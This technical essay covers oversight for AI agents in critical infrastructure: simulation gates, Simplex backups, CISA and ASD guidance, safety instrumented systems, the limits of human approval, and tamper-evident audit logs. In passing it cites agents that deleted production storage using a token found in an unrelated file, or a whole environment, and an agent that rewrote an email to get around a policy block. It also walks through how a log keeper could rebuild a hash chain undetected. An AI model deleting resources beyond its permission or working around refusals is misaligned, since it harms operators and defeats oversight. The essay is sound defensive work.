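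A shield replaces the set *S* in Rafy's rule with a smaller one, which leaves out states that are within limits now but have no safe way forward. The guarantee still depends on having a model that covers everything the environment might do. A rough model of the tank and its rules gave a game with 602 states, and a grid has far more. The N-1 criterion is a compromise that needs less computation because it covers only the next failure. A gate could apply it by repeating the simulation with each remaining line or generator removed in turn.

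### When doing nothing isn't safe

When Rafy's gate refuses a command, the grid stays as it is until a person or another controller acts, which is good only if its present state is safe. In 2006, a refusal at 22:10 would have left the dispatchers with a line near its limit and, according to UCTE, too little time to change the output of power stations.

The release rule can also block a repair. Suppose a line is carrying 130% of its rating, and the agent proposes a change that would bring it down to 110%. The predicted state is still outside *S*, so the gate blocks the change and the line stays at 130%. This could happen in the trials that Rafy left out, in which the grid was already over a limit. An emergency version of the rule could allow any action that reduces an overload and makes no other violation worse.

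The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s, handles refusals differently. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple one. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes that engineers certify the simple controller in advance, along with the decision module that switches between the two. If the complex controller is about to cause harm, the simple one takes over immediately. In one aircraft system that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the plane and pulls it up.

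*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains that the decision module rejects a command if the result might be unstable and otherwise accepts it, without having to establish that it is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has new, complex software for normal control and a backup that uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

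Rafy's rule checks only whether the grid is within its limits. Simplex also requires that a trusted controller could take over from that state. Rafy mentions sending refused commands to a certified controller as one option, but the study doesn't include one. For the town with two lines, the controller might be a short program that reconnects the second line if the first gets too hot.

Certifying a backup controller in advance can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this certification, so the backup can be a program that hasn't been fully verified. A grid gate could do something similar by simulating a recovery plan along with each command and releasing the command only if both stay within limits.

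If the backup is a person, they need good information as much as they need enough time. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant in which every number shown to the operator comes directly from the simulation software. This prevents the language model from misstating a line's load, but the number will still be wrong if the simulation uses wrong data.

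## Government guidance on AI in operational technology, and human approval

When a gate refuses a grid command, it often leaves the decision to an operator. Governments also want a person between an AI system and physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries set out their position on 3 December 2025 in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). Two other US agencies and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK were co-authors.

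The document advises owners of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and waterworks. It creates no legal duties and overrides no existing ones: "All actions taken under this document are voluntary".

### What the December 2025 guidance recommends

The agencies give four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Learn its risks in a plant, train staff and know who is responsible at each stage of the system's life.
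2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Ask whether an established tool would do the job, and plan for problems with data, vendors and old equipment.
3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Assign responsibilities, and test the system away from production first.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** Keep people in charge, and make sure the plant can run without the AI.

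These are too general to decide whether a particular command should go ahead, but some of the detailed advice is more specific.

**Language models.** The agencies' strongest warning, in a table of risks, is that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI can invent plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety. The warning would cover an agent that decides whether a vessel is cool enough to open, but not necessarily one that looks for the cheapest way to run a pump. The distinction is unclear, since the cheapest setting may be unsafe on a hot day.

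**Human oversight.** The agencies advise owners to limit "active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop" (a person who takes part in the decision). The word "limit" allows exceptions, which the agencies don't list. They warn that when AI directly influences control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". If an AI system changes control logic (the program that runs the equipment), they want points at which a person must step in.

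**Failsafe operation.** If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger this switch, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent route back in. An AI system connected this way can't command anything, so an agent that proposes commands needs another way to deliver them, which the agencies don't describe. An operator could type in each approved command, or a gate could collect proposals from a server outside the plant network. Either way, the agent works from exported data, which may be out of date.

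Owners should log the AI's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and give the AI an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. Railway's API did not make this distinction when PocketOS's agent deleted its storage volume.

**Vendors.** Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so owners should ask vendors for:

- a contract that describes the AI features
- a list of software components, and where the models run
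- a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action
- a clear policy on how the vendor uses the plant's data
- the ability to work without a constant internet connection
- a way for the operator to switch AI features off

The agencies' worked examples cover predictive maintenance, in which software reads plant data and recommends repairs. None covers an agent that sends commands, so an owner who wants to use such an agent has to design most of the policy check on its commands alone.

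### What followed in 2026

In April 2026, CISA and four other US government bodies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even one from inside the company's own network. A gate does the same for an AI agent's tool calls. The guide has no section on AI agents, but parts of it affect how a company would control them.

The agencies call emergency access "Non-negotiable" because strict access controls must not endanger the plant. They suggest special emergency accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed audit trail. If a gate fails closed, operators can still issue a command through such an account. The agencies also accept that operators may share privileged accounts. If an agent used a shared account, the log couldn't show whether the agent or a person had acted.

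In May, six agencies from five countries published the newest joint guidance on agents, ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out almost every command to physical equipment. It is stricter than the December guidance, which allows for AI that influences control.

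The six agencies still advise on approving high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. This makes sense because an agent with a low-risk task can stray into a dangerous one, as happened at PocketOS. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also recommend checking permissions at every request, because a decision made once at start-up can become outdated.

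Their proposal to have several agents approve actions with moderate stakes is weaker. Agents can share the same blind spots, as the models in the EvidenceNet tests did, and extra approvals then add little protection.

ASD has since repeated the main points in two notices, which, like the December guidance, are advisory. On 24 July, ASD (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. On 11 August, in response to an incident, ASD (2026) told individuals to have a person review, approve and monitor what agents do.

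### Protection that doesn't depend on the agent

Many plants already have a safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and valves or switches that shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It works whether or not anyone has approved a command.

Suppose a chemical reactor runs at 180 °C and becomes dangerous above 220 °C. The SIS has three temperature sensors of its own. If at least two of them read above 210 °C, it "trips" the reactor by closing the feed valve and turning on full cooling, whatever the control system is doing. Because two sensors must agree, one faulty sensor can't cause or prevent a trip. Engineers usually design an SIS to also shut the equipment down if the SIS itself loses power.

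An SIS therefore needs no information about the agent or its reasoning, but it reacts only to the hazards that its designers measured.

| Agent's mistake | Does the SIS act? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the reactor's target to 230 °C | Yes, at 210 °C | Lost production, but no accident |
| Sets the target to 188 °C, which spoils the product | No | A ruined batch |
| Changes the target every few minutes | No | Valves wear out early |
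| Shuts the reactor down after misreading a healthy sensor | No | An unnecessary shutdown |
| Drains the reactor into a tank that is already full | Only if that tank has its own protection | Possibly a spill |
| Raises the trip limit to 230 °C | No | The reactor can become dangerous before it trips |

CISA's April guide recommends separating safety systems from control systems on the network. For an AI agent, this means that neither its account nor its tools should be able to reach the trip limits, the settings that determine when the safety system shuts equipment down.

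An SIS can also fail, so the risk of an accident depends on how often the plant needs it. If the SIS fails one time in 100 and the reactor overheats once every ten years, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If an agent's mistakes make the reactor overheat once a year, an accident happens about once in 100 years. Operators should therefore investigate every trip an agent causes, even if the SIS worked, and suspend the agent until they understand why the trip happened.

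### Agents that write the control logic

An agent that writes a plant's control logic could affect every command the equipment receives. Today, engineers choose a controller, wire it up, write its program, test the program in simulation and adjust it on site, with AI tools helping at some steps. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "AI-native" approach in which agents take over this work. A person would describe the task, and an agent would write the control program, install it and monitor the running system. The agent could also start maintenance by itself and have a robot do the wiring, and it would keep learning from the plant's data.

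Before installation, the agent would test its program on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the plant. This test would be the workflow's main safeguard, but Liu and colleagues don't report demonstrating it.

Researchers asked an agent running on DeepSeek V4 to write a program for sorting products on a conveyor. The program ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with three coloured lights standing in for the conveyor motor, a sensor and a robot arm. They then changed the task so that a camera had to recognise different products. In both cases, the agent wrote, installed and started a working program with no human help after the prompt.

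This shows that an agent can carry out the sequence of steps, but the researchers report only two cases and no failure rate, so it's unclear how often the agent would get a program wrong. A mistake would also have been harmless, since at worst the program could switch on the wrong light.

The proposal conflicts with the official guidance in several places:

| Subject | AI-native control | Official guidance |
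|---|---|---|
| Changing control logic | The agent writes and installs the new program | A person has to be able to step in |
| Access to the plant | The agent needs a route in to install programs | Data flows out, with no permanent route in |
| Changes over time | The agent keeps learning and can develop new skills | Owners test AI before use and watch for changes in its behaviour |
| Responsibility for safety | Mostly the agent's workflow | "humans are responsible for functional safety" |

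Liu and colleagues agree with the agencies on several points. They call direct, real-time control by AI "a proposition fraught with risk" and want ordinary deterministic programs to drive the equipment, with the AI only writing those programs. Like the agencies, they favour testing in simulation and worry about AI making up information. They also name formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets stated requirements, as a promising research direction.

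A deterministic program can still be wrong. If the agent writes 188 °C where the recipe requires 180 °C, the program will spoil every batch. A simulation will reveal the mistake only if it models product quality, and a formal proof will reveal it only if someone has specified the correct temperature as a requirement.

A company could keep most of the benefit by separating the steps. The agent would write the program and test it in simulation, engineers would review it, and other software would install exactly the version they approved. The same separation keeps an agent from signing its own firmware. This process would be slower than the AI-native workflow, but companies don't often need to rewrite a reactor's control logic within minutes.

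### What a role can express

Companies often control access by giving each person a role, such as operator or maintenance engineer, with a list of permitted actions. *Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) applies this to AI agents on an industrial software platform. The platform has three roles: administrators manage the system, users build and run agents, and clients mostly view results. Before an agent acts, the software checks the role of the person who made the request.

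In Ganie's test of 200 simulated sessions, 50 contained an unauthorised request, such as a client trying to change an agent's configuration. With no access control, all 50 got through. Checking roles alone blocked 44, and adding a second login step raised that to 49. Ganie doesn't explain why six requests passed the role check, which should in principle have stopped every request outside a person's role. The role check alone added only 9 milliseconds to the average response time, and the two checks together added 23 milliseconds.

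The agents in the test looked up documents, predicted equipment failures and answered questions. None of them controlled a plant, so the results say little about whether roles would prevent a dangerous command. The form of the rule gives a clearer answer. In simplified notation, it compares with the simulation gate for the power grid like this:

```
role check:         P(role, action, resource)
simulation gate:    G(state of the plant, action)
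```

The role check does not depend on the state of the plant, so a role that permits opening a drain valve permits it whether the tank below is empty or full. In May, the six agencies likewise warned that static role checks often miss the context of an agent's decisions.

Software can add such context to a role, for example by checking the time, the location or the system's state. Ganie discusses this approach but didn't test it. However, a rule that depends on the tank's level needs a reliable level reading, making it a state check with the same data problems as the grid gate.

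Roles are still useful for setting fixed boundaries. They can let an agent read every sensor but write to none, propose targets for one reactor but not its neighbour, and block its access to trip limits. They can also stop the person who runs an agent from approving its proposals. Amazon's engineers reportedly did not have a second person's approval when Kiro deleted an environment. For old equipment that can't check individual users, CISA's April guide recommends broad roles and other protections, such as separate networks.

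### How reliable is human approval?

The December guidance gives good reasons to involve people. Operators know things about the plant that the AI doesn't, and taking part in decisions keeps them in practice for emergencies. But the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may miss whatever it misses, and gradually lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Neither the December nor the May guidance includes evidence on how many bad proposals a human approver would catch.

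Research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence, suggests that human approvers would let many of an AI's mistakes through. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Trained operators may do better than students, but Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of medical decision software found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

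The best-known figure on how often people approve agents' requests comes from software development, where Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Users may be approving carelessly, or they may be carefully reviewing an agent that mostly asks for reasonable things. If two of an agent's 100 requests were dangerous, a user who approved 93 could have refused both dangerous requests or approved both.

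Sending only suspicious proposals to a person reduces the work, but most of those proposals may still be safe. The December guidance advises owners to compare false alarms with real ones. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are dangerous, and the gate flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. The operator sees 9 dangerous proposals and about 50 safe ones, and never sees the tenth dangerous one. About five out of six flagged proposals are safe, so the operator soon learns that approving them is usually right.

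A company can test its human approvers much as it tests its automatic checks. In a training simulator, it can mix known bad proposals with good ones, and it should count how many of each the operators refuse. The bad proposals should include errors that the automatic checks can't find, since catching those is the main reason to have a person approve actions.

### How many proposals one operator can review

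Control rooms already have limits on how often a system should interrupt an operator. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the British guide EEMUA 191, both widely used, treat about six alarms an hour as acceptable over the long run and about 12 an hour as the most that one operator can manage. Under ISA-18.2, more than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood, during which operators are likely to miss something important.

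These limits were not written for AI proposals, but they allow a rough estimate. A proposal uses the same attention as an alarm and probably takes longer, because the operator has to judge a plan as well as a fact. If each proposal takes as much attention as two alarms, the number an operator can review is:

```
proposals per hour = (alarm limit - alarms already arriving) / 2
```

| Alarms already arriving per hour | Proposals within the acceptable limit (6) | Proposals within the maximum (12) |
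|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The factor of two is a guess, and a company should measure its own. Even if a proposal took only as much attention as one alarm, an operator who already receives four alarms an hour could review only two proposals an hour within the acceptable limit, or eight within the maximum. An agent that proposed one change a minute would produce 60 an hour.

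An agent is likely to make the most proposals when something is going wrong, but alarms also come fastest then, and during a flood of alarms the operator has no time to review proposals. The gate should then hold back every proposal the operator hasn't asked for. If the plant needs faster action than a person can approve, it needs a conventional automatic controller that engineers tested beforehand.

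Human approval is therefore too scarce to require for every action. Engineers could approve a range in advance. For example, they could let the agent move the reactor's target temperature between 178 and 182 °C without asking, provided the gate checks each change and limits how often the agent makes one. The operator would see only proposals outside that range. Changes to control logic are rarer and riskier, and should go through a full engineering review.

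### What an approver needs to see

CISA's April guide describes such a review. Engineers check that the change is technically sound, and others consider its effects on safety, production and maintenance. Someone also checks that it stays within the equipment's physical limits. Management then authorises it, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after the change. This process would take far too long for an ordinary adjustment, but it shows what information an approver needs.

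For the reactor, the operator's screen might show:

```
Proposed change:     raise target from 180 °C to 188 °C
Predicted effect:    188 °C in 40 minutes; cooling valve 92% open (limit 95%)
Present state:       reading 4 seconds old; a separate sensor shows 179.6 °C
Checks passed:       temperature, pressure, cooling capacity
Not checked:         product quality
If you refuse:       reactor stays at 180 °C, which is safe
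To undo:             set target back to 180 °C; takes about 40 minutes
```

This proposal would pass the gate, and the SIS would not act because the temperature stays well below 210 °C. Only a person who knows that 188 °C spoils the product can stop it, and the "Not checked" line shows that person where to look. A screen showing only "Change reactor target? Approve / Refuse" would not help the operator apply that knowledge.

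The predicted effect should come from a simulation and the present state from the plant's own instruments, because the agent may be wrong about both. An operator who has only the agent's summary can check whether the proposal is consistent with it, but not whether the summary is true. The separate sensor matters for the same reason. The December guidance recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including what they can see, hear or feel at the equipment.

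The agent's explanation can still help, but it should appear below the measurements, labeled as the agent's view. In May, the six agencies advised developers to keep persuasive language out of tool descriptions because it can sway an agent's choice of tool. A persuasive proposal could also sway a tired operator.

The operator also needs enough time and a real option to refuse. If refusing a proposal means filling in a form while approving it takes one click, people will approve more. The approval should apply only to the exact change on the screen and expire after a few minutes. If nobody answers, the gate should refuse the proposal, so the engineers who set up the gate must confirm beforehand that the plant is safe without the proposed change.

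## Tamper-evident logs and how to audit them

An auditor may ask about an operator's approval of a reactor change months after the approval expired. By then the main evidence is a log, which the company under audit usually keeps, so the auditor needs to know which kinds of tampering the log would reveal.

### Three meanings of "immutable"

Vendors often call a log "immutable", but the word can mean three different things.

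Write-once storage is meant to prevent anyone from altering a record. It blocks attempts to overwrite or delete a file before a set date. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it in their cloud storage.

A tamper-evident log is designed to make alterations detectable. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) consider it impractical to stop a dishonest log keeper from changing or destroying digital records, so they require the keeper to prove that the records are intact. They object that write-once products are secure only if they operate correctly.

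It can also mean that the log is complete. Neither write-once storage nor cryptography can ensure this, because both protect only the records that were written. To find a missing record, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log, such as the cloud provider's own list of deleted volumes.

### A hash chain of four decisions

Changing one character of a record gives a completely different hash, or fingerprint. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

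```
h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t)
```

Here *r_t* is the record at position *t*, *h_t* is its hash, *H* is the hash function and *h_0* is a fixed starting value. Suppose the gate for the deployment agent writes four records. (The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 64.)

| *t* | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow deletion of `vol-101` | 4c1e |
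| 2 | Allow deletion of `vol-202` | 91d7 |
| 3 | Deny deletion of `vol-303` | 0ab3 |
| 4 | Allow creation of `vol-404` | e652 |

The volume `vol-202` held production data, so the second decision was a mistake. An administrator tries to hide the mistake by changing "Allow" to "Deny" in record 2. An auditor who then computes H(4c1e, *r_2*) gets 7f20 instead of 91d7, so record 2 fails the check.

If the administrator also replaces the stored hash with 7f20, record 2 passes but record 3 fails, because H(7f20, *r_3*) isn't 0ab3. The administrator has to recompute every later hash too, which takes a computer a fraction of a second and produces a valid chain that ends in a different hash, say 28c9. Dropping the last two records is even easier, because the first two already form a valid chain.

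The auditor can detect both changes by comparing the log with an earlier note, kept elsewhere, that the log had four records and ended in e652.

| Change to the log | Auditor with only the log | Auditor who also has the note |
|---|---|---|
| Record 2 altered | Record 2 fails | Record 2 fails |
| Record 2 and its hash altered | Record 3 fails | Record 3 fails |
| Chain rebuilt from record 2 onwards | Finds nothing wrong | Last hash is 28c9, not e652 |
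| Records 3 and 4 dropped | Finds nothing wrong | Two records are missing |

### Checkpoints held by an outside party

The formal version of this note is a checkpoint, a signed statement of how many records the log holds and what its latest hash is. The company sends each checkpoint to someone outside its control, such as its auditor or a customer. The signature stops the company from later denying that it issued the checkpoint. The signature doesn't prevent a rebuild, because whoever holds the signing key can also sign a checkpoint for the rebuilt chain. Detecting a rebuild requires comparing the chain with the outside copy of a checkpoint issued before it.

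A checkpoint protects only the records written before it. If the company sends one every midnight, someone who controls the log can rewrite the day's records at 23:00 without anyone noticing. Crosby and Wallach's design makes this window as short as possible by having the log keeper sign a new checkpoint after every record. The program that submitted the record immediately passes the checkpoint to the auditors. The log is tamper-evident only if at least one auditor is honest and some auditor examines each checkpoint, however well the records are chained.

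A dishonest company could also keep two versions of a log and show each auditor a different one. Each version would be valid and agree with the checkpoints its auditor holds. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) describes this weakness in the public logs that record website security certificates. Auditors can detect conflicting versions by comparing their checkpoints, or the company can publish each checkpoint where everyone sees the same one.

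### Short proofs from a Merkle tree

Checking a hash chain between two checkpoints requires every record between them. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one event is in the chain requires about 800 MB of data. Their prototype, which uses a Merkle tree, needed 3 KB.

A Merkle tree hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For the four records above, it looks like this:

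```
              k  (root)
            /   \
          g       h
         / \     / \
        a   b   c   d
        |   |   |   |
       r1  r2  r3  r4
```

The letters *a* to *d* are the hashes of the records, *g* is the hash of *a* and *b* together, *h* is the hash of *c* and *d*, and *k* is the hash of *g* and *h*. A checkpoint now holds the root *k* and the number of records.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. For record 2, the company gives the auditor the record and the hashes *a* and *h*. The auditor hashes the record to get *b*, combines *a* and *b* to get *g*, then combines *g* and *h*. If the result matches the *k* in the checkpoint, record 2 was in the log in exactly this form. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records, which may be confidential.

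A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the old one. Suppose a log grows from four records to seven. In RFC 9162's layout, the new root is the hash of *k*, the old root, and *l*, a hash that covers records 5 to 7. The auditor already has *k*, so the company only has to supply *l*. If hashing *k* and *l* together gives the new root, nobody has altered, removed or reordered the first four records.

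The proof is longer if the old checkpoint covers only three records, because the company must supply four hashes, *c*, *d*, *g* and *l*. The auditor combines *g* and *c* to get the old root, and uses all four to get the new one. A consistency proof for a log of *n* records needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, or 28 for 80 million records.

Speed is not an obstacle, since Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, far more than most companies' agents will generate. But both proofs cover only the records that were written, so if the gate never recorded a deletion, the tree will still pass verification.

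### What a decision record should hold

An intact log can still be useless if its records leave out what the auditor needs. In *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), checking a rule against a log has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or nobody can tell. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant record contains, nobody can ever tell, no matter how many events the log holds. A company should make sure that the log includes every field its rules depend on.

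| Field | Invented example | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Requester and delegation | Deployment agent, session 77, for M. Ortiz | Who started the action, and who carried it out |
| Exact arguments | `delete_volume("vol-303")` | What the agent asked for |
| Policy version | 14, with a hash of the policy text | Which rules the gate applied |
| Attributes used | environment = "staging", read from the inventory at 14:02:10 | Which facts the gate relied on |
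| Decision | Allow, under the staging rule | What the gate decided, and why |
| Approver | None required | Whether a person agreed |
| Time | 14:02:11 UTC | Which policy should have been in force |
| Link to the effect record | Request number 90af | Where to find out what happened |

Delegation is the easiest log field to get wrong. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which calls an outside service through an add-on. The log names only the second agent, so an auditor can't trace the call back to whoever originally requested it.

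The gate should record the attribute values it was given, because they can change. If someone corrects the label of `vol-303` from "staging" to "production" the next day, an auditor who looks up the current label will conclude that the gate failed to apply its rule. The record shows that the gate was given "staging". The company also has to keep the text of every old version of the policy, because an auditor can't work out the rules from a version number.

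The log must also include the requests that the gate refused. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it and a person approves the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, nobody can tell whether the agent's first request was allowed or the agent worked around a refusal. The execution history of a workflow such as the firmware rollout shows which steps ran but may lack several of these fields.

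The gate has to write the decision record before it releases the call, so the record can't include the outcome yet. The gate can create a request number and send it with the call, so that the provider's record carries the same number. If the provider doesn't accept one, the gate can add a second entry later with the provider's number. If the gate can't write the decision record, it should refuse the action. Otherwise a full disk would let the agent act without a decision record.

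### What to leave out

Auditors, insurers and suppliers receive logs, so logs shouldn't contain passwords, access tokens or signing keys. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and an agent could find one in a log the same way. Most log entries also don't need to include the contents of emails, customer records or documents.

The company has to remove such data before hashing the record, because removing it later breaks the chain. Automatic removal is imperfect. *NovaFabric*, an open-source recorder for agent runs that Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes, searches its files for secrets before sealing them, but by default it detects only known patterns and misses passwords, several kinds of access token and personal data in general. NovaFabric also stores the full text of prompts and model replies at every recording level, including "minimal".

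A safer method is to log only a hash of the sensitive text and keep the text in a separate, restricted store. An auditor with permission can fetch the text and check it against the hash, and the company can delete the text without changing the log. Hashing doesn't hide short or predictable values such as phone numbers, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. NovaFabric has an experimental alternative that encrypts personal data under a separate key for each person. Destroying a person's key makes their data unreadable without changing the sealed files.

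Removing too much from a log can also stop auditors from checking whether a rule was followed, for example if the rule limits refunds to $500 and the log hides the amounts. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with privacy law, but they don't offer a solution. A sensible starting point is to keep every value that a rule tests and remove the rest.

### Omega: a log inside protected hardware

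If the company can't be trusted with its own log, the log can be put where neither the company nor its cloud provider can reach it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that does this. Omega runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the cloud provider can't read or alter it.

Omega divides the machine into levels of privilege. Agents run at the lowest level and have no direct network access. They must call tools through the orchestrator, a program at a higher level that checks each request with Open Policy Agent. That higher level also logs agent launches, model requests, tool calls, messages between agents and policy decisions. The log is stored outside the protected machine, so Omega encrypts each entry and numbers it with a trusted counter. If someone replaces the log with an older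 copy, its numbers no longer match the counter.

The processor can also sign a report of which software the machine has loaded. This is called attestation, and it lets an auditor verify that a log came from a genuine copy of Omega. Bodea and colleagues used an automated tool to prove that their attestation protocol has the intended properties, assuming the hardware works correctly.

The auditor therefore has to trust AMD and Nvidia, which make the hardware, and Omega's own software, but not the cloud provider. That software is a lot of code, including a Linux system and an orchestrator written in Python. Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks or side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing or power use. It also assumes that a tool keeps behaving properly once Omega has verified it.

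The prototype doesn't yet have the separation between privilege levels that would keep agents away from the log, so Bodea and colleagues ran their tests without it. They estimate that it would add at most 0.03% to the time an agent takes, but the estimate doesn't show that the separation works.

### NovaFabric: "intact" and "trusted" are different results

NovaFabric records an agent's run as a folder of ordinary files, which the operator can seal afterwards. A seal has up to three parts: a signature, a timestamp from an outside service and an entry in a Merkle-tree log. If someone later edits any sealed file, verification fails.

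NovaFabric's verifier distinguishes between a record that is intact and one that is trustworthy. Anyone can create a key and sign with it, so a valid signature proves who signed only if the auditor already knows whose key it is. Anyone can also set up a timestamp service and choose the time, so the verifier marks a timestamp as "unanchored" unless the auditor has named a service to trust.

The log has the same weakness as the four-record chain. By default, nobody outside signs or keeps its root, so an inclusion proof stored with a record shows only that the record and the proof match. NovaFabric has an experimental feature that lets outside witnesses sign the root, and an auditor should insist on this or another outside checkpoint. The checkpoint must also include the number of records, because two different logs could have the same root in an older version. That version repeated the last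 hash in any row of the tree with an odd number of hashes, so a log of three records had the same root as a log of four in which the third record was entered twice.

An auditor also can't assume that NovaFabric recorded everything. If the recorder has a problem, the agent keeps running by default, and NovaFabric logs the gap in a file that the seal covers. Letting the agent continue is reasonable for a recorder, because users don't want it to stop their work, but it would be wrong for a gate. NovaFabric's own policy checks mostly cover which versions go into production and who may export evidence, not the agent's tool calls. If Open Policy Agent isn't installed, all but one of these checks allow every request, with only a warning.

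Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists these limits in detail but presents no new experiments. The list helps an auditor more than a claim that the log is immutable.

### Auditable Agents: a framework and three experiments

Nian and colleagues work out what an auditor needs to reach a verdict. The auditor has to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether that complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is reliable. Their framework covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool needs prior approval", and not rules such as "reveal nothing that could identify the customer".

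One scheme grades a log's integrity from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 allows only additions, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures. But level 3 doesn't require an outside checkpoint, so a log can reach the top grade even if the holder of the signing key can rebuild and re-sign it.

Their evidence comes from three separate experiments:

- **Before deployment.** A program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of cases, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. These are security findings, so they are only indirect evidence about how well anyone could audit the projects.
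- **During operation.** AEGIS, the gate by Yuan and colleagues, blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its 8.3-millisecond median delay includes the trip to the gate and back. AEGIS signs and chains its records, but they identify only the agent that made the call, not the chain of delegation behind it.
- **After the logs are lost.** The researchers hid a statistical signal in the word choices of four to six cooperating agents. They could then assign 82–87% of the final text's tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a test with all the agents' names removed, agent-level attribution was 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods.

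The second experiment is the most relevant to gates because it shows that a gate can write signed records without noticeably slowing an agent. The third experiment's results are far too uncertain to settle who was responsible for damage. All three experiments used tools the researchers had built themselves, and nobody has yet fully audited a deployed system with this framework.

| System | What protects the log | Whom the auditor must still trust |
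|---|---|---|
| Omega | Protected hardware, encryption and a trusted counter | AMD, Nvidia and the makers of Omega |
| NovaFabric | Signatures, timestamps and a Merkle tree, if the operator turns on sealing | The operator, unless outsiders supply the timestamp and keep the root |
| AEGIS, as tested in *Auditable Agents* | A signed hash chain | Whoever holds the signing key |

### An audit in five steps

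An auditor can work through the records of any gate in this order:

1. **Verify the chain against an outside checkpoint.** Recompute the hashes, or ask for a consistency proof, and note which records are newer than the checkpoint. Even a full check is fast, since NovaFabric needs about two seconds for a million entries.
2. **Match decisions to effects in both directions.** Get the effect records directly from the cloud provider if possible. Look for a decision behind every effect, which exposes actions that bypassed the gate. Then look for the effect of every decision, which exposes failed actions and refused requests that went ahead anyway.
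3. **Re-evaluate a sample of decisions.** Feed the recorded arguments and attributes into the recorded policy version and see whether the decision is the same. Check separately that this version was the one in force.
4. **Review policy changes and exceptions.** Find out who made each change, who approved it and whether it permitted more than before. Every exception needs an owner and an end date. Look for any period in which the gate only logged its decisions or was set to fail open.
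5. **Examine approvals.** Check that the approver was someone other than the requester and approved these exact arguments before the action took place.

In the third step, software can rerun every decision if the policy engine is deterministic. The auditor needs a sample for the slower work of checking attributes against their sources. If 5% of decisions relied on a wrong attribute, a random sample of 59 decisions would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should also check every deletion of production data, because deletions may be too rare to appear in a random sample.

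The fifth step depends on how the company links signatures to people. In versions of NovaFabric before 0.107, one person could propose and approve a change to a protected label by giving a second name. The current version compares the people and keys on a list that the operator keeps, so an auditor has to ask who can edit that list.

### Auditing six records

Suppose the deployment agent worked for one day under two policies. Version 14 let it delete any staging volume. Version 15 took effect at noon and required a person's approval to delete any volume larger than 500 GB. Each row of the table pairs the gate's record with the cloud provider's. The auditor holds a checkpoint from 13:30.

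| No. | Time | Volume | Gate's decision record | Provider's effect record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
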